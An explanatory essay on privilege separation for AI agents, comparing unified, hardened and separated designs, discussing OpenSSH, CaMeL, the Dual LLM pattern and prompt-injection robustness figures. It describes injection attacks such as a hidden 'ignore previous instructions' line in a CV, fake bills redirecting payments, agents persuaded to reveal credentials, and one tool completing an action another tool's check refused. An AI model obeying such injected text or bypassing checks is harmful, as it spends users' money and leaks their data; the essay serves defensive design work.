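# Privilege separation for AI agents and what it costs in availability

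## What privilege separation is and how the three designs differ

Privilege separation divides a program into components that each have only the permissions their task needs and communicate through a narrow interface. If an attacker takes over one component, or a bug makes it misbehave, the damage should be limited to what that component's permissions allow. Login servers and mail systems have worked this way for more than twenty years, and researchers now apply the idea to AI agents, which read text written by strangers while holding their users' passwords and payment details. Privilege separation also reduces availability, because a component can't do what the user wants if it lacks the permission, and every check between components can block, delay or break legitimate work.

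### Agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that turns its output into actions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts as one or more models that plan and choose steps, a memory of earlier work, and tools, which are functions that fetch information from the outside world or change something in it. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the model calls tools in a loop until it finishes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants every recent email about an event summarised in a text file. The agent has to search the user's email, retrieve the matching messages and write the summary to disk.

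Those tools need credentials, such as a mailbox password or a bank token, which give the agent authority. Authority here means the power to cause a consequential action, whether or not anyone meant to grant that power. An assistant with a general-purpose bank token can pay anybody, even if its owner meant it to pay only the electricity bill.

Prompt injection happens when an agent's model treats text in the material it is processing as an instruction and follows it. In an example from The Record, a news site, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The system may follow that line instead of reading it as part of the document. The candidate can do this just by applying for the job, without access to the recruiter's computers.

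Models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive the operator's rules, the user's request and a stranger's document as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes detectors, special training and markers around untrusted text as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. The post recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Even if nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore an injected instruction, a designer can use privilege separation to limit what happens after the model follows one. The same limits apply when a model misreads an invoice and no attacker is involved.

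### The principles of 1975

Most of the vocabulary comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. They described these principles as warnings more than absolute rules. Four of the eight matter most for agents.

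*Least privilege* requires every program and user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident and shortens the list of programs to audit when something goes wrong. *Complete mediation* requires an authority check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

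*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system denies access by default and the designer lists the conditions that allow it. The original argument is that a mistake in a list of permissions usually causes a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been denied, perhaps for years. But the people who notice the refusal are legitimate users who couldn't get their work done, so even in the original argument, the safer default reduces availability.

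The fourth principle, *separation of privilege*, means requiring two keys for one lock, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Privilege separation, despite the similar name, means splitting a program into parts with different permissions. A payment program that needs two managers' approval but runs entirely as administrator has separation of privilege but not privilege separation.

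### How OpenSSH split a login server

The standard worked example is OpenSSH, free software for logging in to a computer remotely. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes its redesign. Before the redesign, the server started a new process for each connection, and that process kept superuser privileges (full control of the machine) until the connection ended. It needed them only occasionally, for instance to prove the server's identity with a private key or to open a terminal for the user. The same process also parsed data from the internet, so one programming error in the parsing could give control of the machine to someone who had never logged in.

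The redesign uses two processes per connection, a privileged monitor and an unprivileged child:

1. The monitor starts the child. The child switches to an otherwise unused user identity and confines itself to an empty directory where it can't create files. From then on it handles all the network traffic.
2. A socket, a private two-way channel, joins the two. When the child needs something privileged, it sends a request carrying a type number. The monitor looks the type up in a table, checks whether the current stage of the login permits it, performs the operation itself and returns the result.
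3. The table opens gradually. At the start the child may make only two kinds of request, once each: one for encryption parameters and one for a signature. After the exchange of encryption keys it may only ask whether a user name is valid. Requests to check a password or a user's key come after that.
4. Once the monitor has confirmed the login, the child hands over its working state and exits. The monitor starts a new child under the identity of the logged-in user. The new child has that user's permissions and must still ask the monitor for anything beyond them, such as a terminal.

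The signature request is an example of what "narrow" means. The server has to sign a summary of the values exchanged with the client. The child sends this summary and gets a signature back, without ever receiving the private key. An attacker who controls the child can misuse that one request, but can't steal the key and use it to impersonate the server later.

Provos and colleagues assume that an attacker completely controls the child. Before login, that control doesn't let the attacker read the server's files, interfere with other people's sessions or become superuser. The attacker can still open network connections from the machine, learn some things about it and use up processor time. The attacker can also send the monitor malformed requests in the hope of finding a bug, so the monitor's interface has to be small and deserves the closest audit. Any invalid request makes the monitor shut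 down. Since each connection has its own monitor, this ends only the attacker's session.

The evidence in the 2003 paper is mostly retrospective. After the split, 67.7% of the code, including libraries, ran without privilege, and the authors estimated that about two thirds of future bugs would not lead to privilege escalation. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. Past flaws are stronger evidence. The paper describes five that could give an attacker superuser rights, and the split contains all of them. One was in a third-party compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have caught it. Some of the five were unknown when the authors wrote the separated version.

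Privilege separation added little overhead to OpenSSH. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, and the change touched about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added roughly 3,000 new ones. The same result is harder to achieve for agents. OpenSSH's privileged operations were few and known in advance, and the monitor could recognise an improper request from the stage of the login, whereas an agent's proper permissions depend on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The right permissions cover only that issue and its comment box, and they change with the user's next request, so a developer can't write a table of them beforehand.

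*SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024) reviews 211 research efforts on software compartmentalisation, which generalises what OpenSSH did. It notes that when developers set the boundaries between components by hand, components with too many permissions weaken security and components with too few make the program unreliable.

### One assistant, built three ways

Suppose an assistant can read a woman's email and send payments from her bank account. She asks it to pay her electricity bill when it arrives. An attacker sends an email that looks like the bill but contains hidden instructions to pay a different account.

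In a *unified* design, one component reads the inbox, decides what to do and holds the bank token. If the model follows the hidden text, it sends the money. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that deployed agents generally look like this. They compared agents with a checklist of 116 operating-system mechanisms and judged 65 missing, including privilege separation. They based most of these judgments on documentation and design rather than experiments, but the experiments they ran on three coding agents mostly agreed.

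A *hardened* design keeps that component and adds defences to it. The operator can instruct the model never to take payment orders from an email, train it to resist such orders, screen the inbox with a detector, or run the whole assistant in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach on the machine. These defences may make the theft less likely, but the component that receives the email still holds the bank token, and the sandbox has to allow payments because making them is part of the assistant's job.

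A *separated* design divides the work so that the component exposed to the email cannot move money by itself. One version has four parts. A reader opens the email and fills in a form with three fields: payee, amount and due date. A planner receives her request and the form, but never the email, and proposes a payment. A policy gate, which is ordinary code outside any model, checks the proposal against a list of payees and a spending limit that she set. A payer holds the bank token and makes only the payments that the gate approves.

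| | Unified | Hardened | Separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads incoming mail | Assistant | Assistant, behind a detector | Reader |
| Proposes a payment | Assistant | Assistant, with added instructions and training | Planner |
| Can refuse a payment | No other component | No other component | Policy gate |
| Holds the bank token | Assistant | Assistant | Payer |
| If injected text controls the part that reads mail | It can pay anyone | It can pay anyone | It can fill in the form falsely |

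The hijacked reader can still enter the wrong amount on the form, causing her to overpay her real electricity company, up to the limit. It can't redirect the money to the attacker unless the attacker is already on her list. The form also has to stay narrow, because a free-text "notes" field could let the hidden instruction reach the planner.

Published designs separate privileges at different points. Many separate a privileged agent that selects actions from a quarantined agent that handles untrusted data. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) traces this family of designs back to OpenSSH. *Parallax* (2026) separates the reasoning process from the engine that executes its decisions.

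A design is unified or hardened if an attacker who fully controls whatever reads the mail can move money without another component's approval, however many other defences the design has. This classification applies to an action more than to a product. If the reader above could also send email, the assistant would be separated for payments but unified for leaking her correspondence. A confirmation prompt ("Approve this payment?") separates an action if code outside the model enforces it on every route to the bank, but not if it is attached to one tool and another tool reaches the same account. Li and colleagues found this kind of gap in the coding agents they tested, where one tool had the check and another did the job that the check had refused.

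A separated system can also be hardened, as OpenSSH was, so the categories can be combined. Miller (2011), in *sandbox pre-auth privsep child*, pointed out that an attacker who controlled the unprivileged child process could still open network connections and probe the operating system's kernel for bugs, and proposed sandboxing it. Later versions split the server further, and OpenSSH 10.0 moved the code that handles logins into a program with its own memory. The email assistant could likewise have a detector in front of its reader. All of this relies on whatever keeps the components apart, which is normally an operating system. Some high-security equipment uses a separation kernel, a minimal core built only for that purpose.

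### Three ratios for comparing them

Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of its use. A comparison of agent designs needs to cover the same ground, and three ratios do it:

- The unauthorised action rate is the number of unauthorised actions that the system executes, divided by the number of attempts to cause one. An unauthorised action is one that the system's policy or its user did not permit.
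- The contamination rate is the number of components, or of runs, that untrusted or corrupted content reaches when they should not depend on it, divided by the total number of components or runs.
- Availability is the number of legitimate tasks that the system completes, and completes in time, divided by the number that users submit.

An assistant can get a perfect score on the first ratio by refusing every request, so that ratio alone can rank a useless assistant above a useful one. Suppose testers send 100 malicious emails and 200 genuine requests to each of two assistants. The first refuses everything. It makes no unauthorised payments, so it scores 0 out of 100, and if it never opens the emails, it also avoids contamination. But its availability is 0 out of 200. The second makes 3 unauthorised payments and completes 180 of the genuine requests, for rates of 3% and 90%.

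Real designs make the same trade to a smaller degree. If the electricity company changes its bank account, the policy gate will refuse a genuine bill. To the customer, this false denial looks much like the third kind of violation, though no intruder is involved. A payment that waits for approval until after the due date also counts against availability. The denominators also matter, because a study that tries only weak attacks will report a low unauthorised action rate for almost any design.

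Before version 10.4, if the OpenSSH server on Linux could not switch on its sandbox, it logged the error and kept running. Version 10.4 made that failure fatal (OpenSSH, 2026). The server now fails closed, meaning that it does not run when a protection is missing, and administrators whose systems don't support the sandbox have to turn it off deliberately when they build the software.

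## The unified agent and how far hardening goes

The unified email assistant keeps all its permissions in one place, so any text that changes the model's output can affect everything the assistant is allowed to do. An attacker can go after either money or the owner's correspondence by changing only the wording of that text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes the dangerous combination as untrusted input, access to private data and the ability to act on the outside world. The assistant has all three, and it needs them to pay a bill that arrives by email.

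They also point out that authorisation depends on context and can't be determined from the text alone. "Pay this account" is a proper instruction if the user types it and an attack if a stranger hides it in an invoice. To tell the two apart, the model needs reliable information about where the sentence came from.

### The inseparability argument

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that models of the usual kind can't guarantee that they will keep that information and act on it. Their argument covers systems that meet three conditions:

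- Trusted instructions and untrusted content go through the same network.
- Nothing in the architecture enforces a separation between them that an attacker can't forge or alter.
- The network's own output decides whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory.

They want such a system to have *semantic-faithful control*, which means that if two untrusted texts mean the same thing for the task, the system should make the same decisions about refusals, tools and memory. For example, adding a string of meaningless characters to an email shouldn't turn a refusal into a payment. This is a weak requirement, because an assistant that obeyed every emailed payment order, however the sender had encoded it, would satisfy it.

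The argument then runs as follows:

1. The network can't perfectly recover the source of a text from its own representations. It converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and "pay" gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error in guessing the source is ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations, which is 0 if they have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. A distance of 0.9 would leave an error of 5%.
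2. Untrusted text influences the decision. At each layer, the network updates its state with a weighted sum over the tokens it has read, including the stranger's. It can't give those tokens zero weight and still summarise the email.
3. Training can't cover every variant. There are endless ways to rewrite a text without changing its meaning, and good behaviour on the finite number seen in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

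Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence working only inside the shared network can guarantee semantic-faithful control. They don't claim that all defences are equally weak or that defending is futile. One step of their proof overreaches by treating a variant that training didn't cover as one on which the model fails. A model may behave correctly on text it has never seen, so the argument supports only the claim that correct behaviour isn't guaranteed.

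The overlap in step 1 is established for raw tokens, since between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts, depending on the model family, also appeared in ordinary users' messages. For the deeper layers, where the network has taken context into account, the overlap is an assumption. Pant and colleagues support it with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A statistical distance between the two kinds of text rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. But this statistic can't establish overlap, because two sets of points can lie close together without sharing any. Their behavioural test is also weak evidence of danger, because two small models refused all five injection techniques and only the length and framing of their answers changed.

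Developers already put markers around untrusted text, but Pant and colleagues argue that attackers can forge them, and that a token's position only shows where it is in the sequence. An operator could strip forged markers from incoming mail, but the stranger's words would still enter the sum in step 2.

The argument does not apply to three kinds of architecture. The first processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders that meet only through a restricted interface. The second structurally prevents untrusted tokens from influencing the computations that control actions. In the third, an external policy engine decides on tool calls and memory writes, as the policy gate does in the separated email assistant. Pant and colleagues also exempt networks in which every token has an unforgeable source label, and cite ASIDE, a design that gives instructions and data different embeddings. This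 exemption seems generous, because a label helps only if the network uses it correctly, and in ASIDE the network would presumably still have to learn that through training.

Bhattarai and Vu reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. If a system distinguishes commands from data by their content, and the attacker writes the content, the attacker can in principle write something that passes for a command. They give only a proof sketch, and they extend the argument to detectors and supervising models that read the same text as the agent.

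### Satellites whose components trust one another

A system can have this kind of exposure without containing a language model. More than 40 NASA missions have used the agency's Core Flight System, which divides a spacecraft's software into applications for jobs such as navigation, imaging and radio. *Trust Without Boundaries* (Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues, 2026) found that these applications all share one memory space. Any of them can restart another or change the spacecraft's clock, and the message system that connects them doesn't check who sent a command.

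They put a malicious application into NASA's spacecraft simulator and allowed it only the documented interfaces that every application gets. In five experiments, it:

- shut down and restarted an unrelated application;
- sent messages under another application's identity;
- operated a device that wasn't its own;
- did so in a way that operators on the ground couldn't reliably distinguish from a proper command;
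- resumed its altered behaviour after a reset.

All 18 operational components in the simulator's standard configuration were exposed to at least one of these attacks. Vanlyssel and colleagues also examined four other flight software frameworks, mostly through their documentation. Two of them run applications as separate processes, but they found no mandatory authorisation of requests between components in any of the four. The study assumes that malicious code is already on board, so it measures the damage after a compromise but doesn't estimate how likely a compromise is.

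Flight software of this sort has many components, but its design is unified because each component can use much of the authority of the whole. An agent is unified in the same way if its planner, memory and tools all run with the same credentials. An attack is easier to start on the agent than on the flight software, since a sentence in an email may be enough.

### What each kind of hardening changes

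Much of the practical evidence on hardening comes from NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, in which the company's red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses) describes six months of testing. Four failures kept recurring: anyone on the internal network could use the agent, its tools could run arbitrary code, it could connect to any outside address, and it could read passwords and keys stored in plain text. The post gives no success rates, and one of the sandboxes it recommends is NVIDIA's own.

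The defence the testers met most often was a rule in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Such rules change behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than when accessed without a system prompt. But NVIDIA's testers regularly got agents to comply by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. The rule hadn't removed any of the agent's permissions, so a persuaded agent could still use them all.

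Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks and reinforces resistance to them. OpenAI generates the attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained for the purpose. In one OpenAI comparison, GPT-Red successfully attacked the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the failure rate on attacks hidden in third-party content fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with Astra, then the company's newest model. OpenAI used GPT-Red in both the training and this test, so results from outside attackers are better evidence. Training makes the model less likely to misuse the bank token, but the model still holds it.

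A detector screens incoming material for injections before the agent acts on it. Developers tend to report the combined effect of all the safeguards around a model, so the detector's share is hard to isolate. For its browser agent running Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% with the model alone, 7.6% with its original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports a drop from 31.5% to 0.5% per attempt on a different test. Any injection that gets past the detector reaches an agent that still has its full authority, and a detector that reads only text will miss instructions inside an image. A detector can also cause a false denial by flagging a genuine bill.

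An output filter on the agent's replies can stop a password from appearing in the chat, but it can't reverse a payment the agent has already sent. Some operators instead have a second language model review each command before it runs. NVIDIA found that these reviewers tend to accept routine developer commands, such as installing a software package, even though a malicious package can run an attacker's code. If ordinary code reviewed the commands and the agent couldn't bypass it, that code would be a policy gate, and the design would be privilege-separated.

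A sandbox around the whole agent limits the files, programs and network addresses it can reach. Strict limits on outbound connections slowed NVIDIA's testers and made their attacks less reliable, because they had to do everything through the conversation with the agent. They could still extract credentials, because the agent could read keys stored inside its sandbox and revealed them in the chat after gradual persuasion. Even if the sandbox never fails, the agent keeps all its authority over whatever is inside and over every channel the sandbox permits. The discussion of physical isolation covers how strong sandboxes are.

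NVIDIA also recommends keeping credentials in a separate manager that issues short-lived tokens for narrow purposes. This begins to divide the agent's authority, so it goes beyond hardening in the strict sense.

### Current robustness figures

The most widely used comparison comes from Gray Swan, a security company that tests whether instructions hidden in untrusted content can redirect an agent. Its main figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the figures Anthropic published with Opus 5 in July 2026, and OpenAI's September card has figures for Astra. Gray Swan has since launched its own tracker, covered in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

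| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic, via Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic, via Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic, via Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic, via Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, via iAfrica |
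| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (NVIDIA, open-weight) | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, via iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results, perhaps because the attacks or the model's settings differed. A gap of a few points is therefore a poor basis for ranking two models from different sources. The gap between the best closed models and the weakest open ones is too large for such differences to explain. Fakti.bg reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot, another open-weight developer.

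Results for a single model also vary with the setting and the route of the attack. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* puts Sol's failure rate at about 0.05% when the user attacks it directly and 3.77% when the attack arrives inside other material. These rates come from a set of test attacks and don't give the probability of a breach in actual use.

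In the best result so far, no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. The result is also compatible with the inseparability argument, which rules out a guarantee but doesn't imply any particular failure rate for a given model.

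### What repeated attempts do

An attacker can send more than one email. Suppose a defence misses each attempt with probability p. It stops a single attempt with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it stops all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a defence stops 99% of attacks (p = 1%), an attacker who tries 100 times (n = 100) has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. Reducing p to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 9.5%, but it returns to about 63% if the attacker can make 1,000 attempts.

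Attempts are often not independent, so the real success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Suppose that one assistant in a hundred always falls for a certain kind of email and the other 99 never do. An assistant picked at random has a 1% chance of failing, whether it is attacked once or a hundred times. Real results lie between this case and the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. Some scenarios seem to be much harder to attack than others, so the easy ones fail early and later attempts add less. The gap is smaller for Opus 5. Starting from its single-attempt rate of 0.2%, the formula predicts 3.0% after 15 attempts, and the measured rate is 2.0%.

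The formula can also be too optimistic, because attackers learn from their failures. Defences generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them than against a fixed set of attacks, and Pant and colleagues note that many are broken within weeks of publication. An operator can limit repeated attempts by blocking a sender after the first one detected, though an attacker can easily get a new email address.

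If someone sends one malicious email to each of 10,000 assistants, and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of thefts is 100 whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all the assistants run the same model, the outcomes may be so strongly correlated that most campaigns fail completely and an occasional one succeeds against almost every assistant.

### The case for hardening

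Hardening takes little effort. An operator can add a rule to the system prompt in minutes and can get the benefit of adversarial training by switching to a newer model. A hardened agent also keeps all its functions. If the electricity company changes its bank account, a hardened assistant can read the letter, check with the owner and pay the new account, whereas the change would stop the separated assistant.

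Hardening also reduces mistakes that happen without an attacker. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and its overall rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra, a newer model that OpenAI had trained to take more care with consequential actions, made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of cases without the policy, about the same as Sol with it, and in 4.3% with the policy. The policy didn't reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates will overstate everyday error. They also measure only bad outcomes, not the time users lose to approval requests.

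In a separated assistant, a better-trained reader also makes fewer of the errors that a policy gate lets through, such as a wrong payment amount that is still below the spending limit.

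## Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

How much protection the separated email assistant gives depends on what its reader can pass to the model that chooses the actions. Free text can carry an injected instruction, but if the reader can pass nothing, that model has to choose actions without knowing what the email contains.

### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant's work between two language models. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools. A quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes it may "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them. It runs the tools and stores their results under variable names. The privileged model works with these names and never receives the contents.

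Willison's own example was a request to summarise an email. For the electricity bill, the same procedure would go like this:

1. The owner asks the assistant to pay her bill, and the controller passes her request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email from the electricity company. The controller fetches it, stores it as EMAIL and reports only that EMAIL now exists.
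3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the account number and the amount in EMAIL. The controller inserts the real text into that request, so the quarantined model reads the bill and any instruction hidden in it. The controller stores the answers as ACCOUNT and AMOUNT.
4. The privileged model asks for a payment of AMOUNT to ACCOUNT. The controller fills in the values and sends the money.

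The privileged model receives the owner's request, three variable names and notices that steps have finished. An instruction in the email to forward the owner's whole inbox has no effect, because the quarantined model can't send email and the privileged model never reads the instruction.

The payment is less safe because hidden text can make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number, and step 4 then sends the money there. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes that an attacker may have altered. The Dual LLM pattern protects the *control flow*, meaning which actions run and in what order, but an attacker can still manipulate the *data flow*, meaning the values that go into those actions.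 Willison accepted the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

He had never been enthusiastic about his own pattern and called it "pretty bad" in the original post. It makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use, and a single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The user also sees the quarantined model's summary, which could trick her into pasting private data into an attacker's website.

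### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to protect the data flow as well. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan in advance as a program in a restricted version of Python. For the bill, the program might be:

```
email   = get_latest_email("electricity company")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
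amount  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", email)
send_payment(account, amount)
```

An interpreter, again ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The program calls the quarantined model like any other function, and each call can specify the format of the answer, such as an email address.

The interpreter attaches a label called a capability to every value as it runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this label as a record of where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values the program derived from which others, so it can trace the account number back to an email. Before each tool call, it runs a security policy, a short function that checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call. This is a form of policy gate. A payment policy could allow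 payments to accounts on the owner's list and require her approval for any other. A hijacked quarantined model can still return the attacker's account number, but the policy can stop the payment.

Somebody has to write those policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the risk that users who face constant approval requests will start approving everything. On the other hand, the quarantined model's task is easier than the planner's, so it can be a small model on the user's machine. In that case, the company that supplies the planner never receives the user's email.

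The labels aren't completely reliable. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formally verified alternative, identified a gap in how CaMeL handles errors. When a program fails, the planner starts a new attempt without any labels, even though the error message may depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors the messages to reduce the leak, but this gives no formal guarantee. The interpreter can also miss indirect influence. Suppose a program sets "overdue" to false and changes it to true only if the email mentions a reminder. If there is no reminder, the value stays false because of the email's contents, but the interpreter may still label it as trusted.

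CaMeL's policies also look at one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes, which no check on a single call can express. Their extension converts the plan into a finite-state machine and checks it against rules about whole executions before any tool runs. One of their rules is

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

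AG means "at every point on every possible path", and a tainted value is one that depends on untrusted content. The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted content. It would stop the theft but also stop the assistant from paying a genuine electricity bill, because the amount arrives by email.

### CaMeL's security and task completion

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workplace, Slack, banking and travel settings, and hides attackers' instructions in the data that tools return. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a full run by an outside team in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks (29.9%). *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) also reports no successful attacks, with 30.9% of tasks completed. Without a defence, the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed 61.9% of tasks,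 but 41.5% of attacks succeeded. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks, completed 31.0% of tasks and was the slowest of the methods tested.

These runs agree closely on security, but their completion rates also depend on the test setup and the planner model. Hu and colleagues allowed the planner three attempts at a working program instead of the usual ten, and they put the original paper's figure at about 35%. The planner's ability matters more. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

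Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without security policies, so their figures show the effect of planning in advance but not the effect of refusals under those policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that turning the policies on roughly halved CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, to 37.5%. With the policies off, some injections succeeded. The paper's own system, Randori, completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with policies on, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Sixteen tasks are a small sample, but the result suggests that part of the loss comes from CaMeL's particular policies and interpreter, and that other separated designs could avoid it.

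CaMeL also needs tool descriptions that specify the exact output format, because the planner has to write the code that parses a tool's output before any output exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these specifications to both of their benchmarks, though they consider this a small, one-time job. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison because CaMeL's interpreter and benchmark-specific policies could not be carried over without replacing the core of the defence.

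### Passing only numbers and fixed choices

Willison's 2023 post allowed one exception to the rule that nothing from the quarantined model may reach the privileged one. If the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is in the set and pass it on. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* extends this exception into a full design. The quarantined model may send whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. It may send free text only as a sealed variable that the privileged model can pass along but can't read.

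This blocks injected instructions because the attacker can't put words into any of the permitted types. The attacker can influence which number or option the privileged model receives, but the developer sets the options in advance. A channel with N possible messages carries at most log₂N bits. Two whole-number scores from 0 to 10 allow 121 combinations, or about 7 bits, which is far too little for a sentence. A whole number with no size limit could be a loophole because a few hundred digits could encode a paragraph, although the privileged model would have to decode it. The design limits the length of lists to prevent this sort of attack, and limiting the size of each number would do the same.

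The paper tests the design on three tasks that a strict Dual LLM assistant can't do well, because the acting model needs to know something about the untrusted text:

- A shopping agent chooses products partly by their reviews. The quarantined model turns each review into two scores, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model gets the medians and the number of reviews. Provided that a hijacked review can change only its own scores, one such review among many has little effect on a median.
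- A scheduling agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model converts the other person's messages into a list of time slots, and the privileged model compares them with the user's calendar.
- A bug-fixing agent repairs software from reports that anyone can submit. The quarantined model reads the report and sends a bug category from a list of about fifty, together with file numbers and line numbers. A planner that has never read the report writes three repair plans, and a quarantined judge that has read it returns the number of the best one.

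| Task | Completed, undefended | Completed, separated | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

Each test used one fixed attack text, so the finding of zero successful attacks is mainly a check that the software worked as designed. The reason to think the design is secure is that no free text passes from the part that reads to the part that acts.

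The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes because the useful part of a bug report is often a description of what the program should have done, which a category and a line number can't convey. The same problem arises whenever the acting model needs the meaning of the text, for instance to answer the arguments in a letter. Finding the right format also takes work, and the one for bug fixing needed considerable testing on a separate set of bugs.

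The email assistant's form would fit these types, with the payee chosen from the owner's list. But an account number is also a number, so if the developer lets the quarantined model send one, the format will accept either the attacker's account number or the electricity company's.

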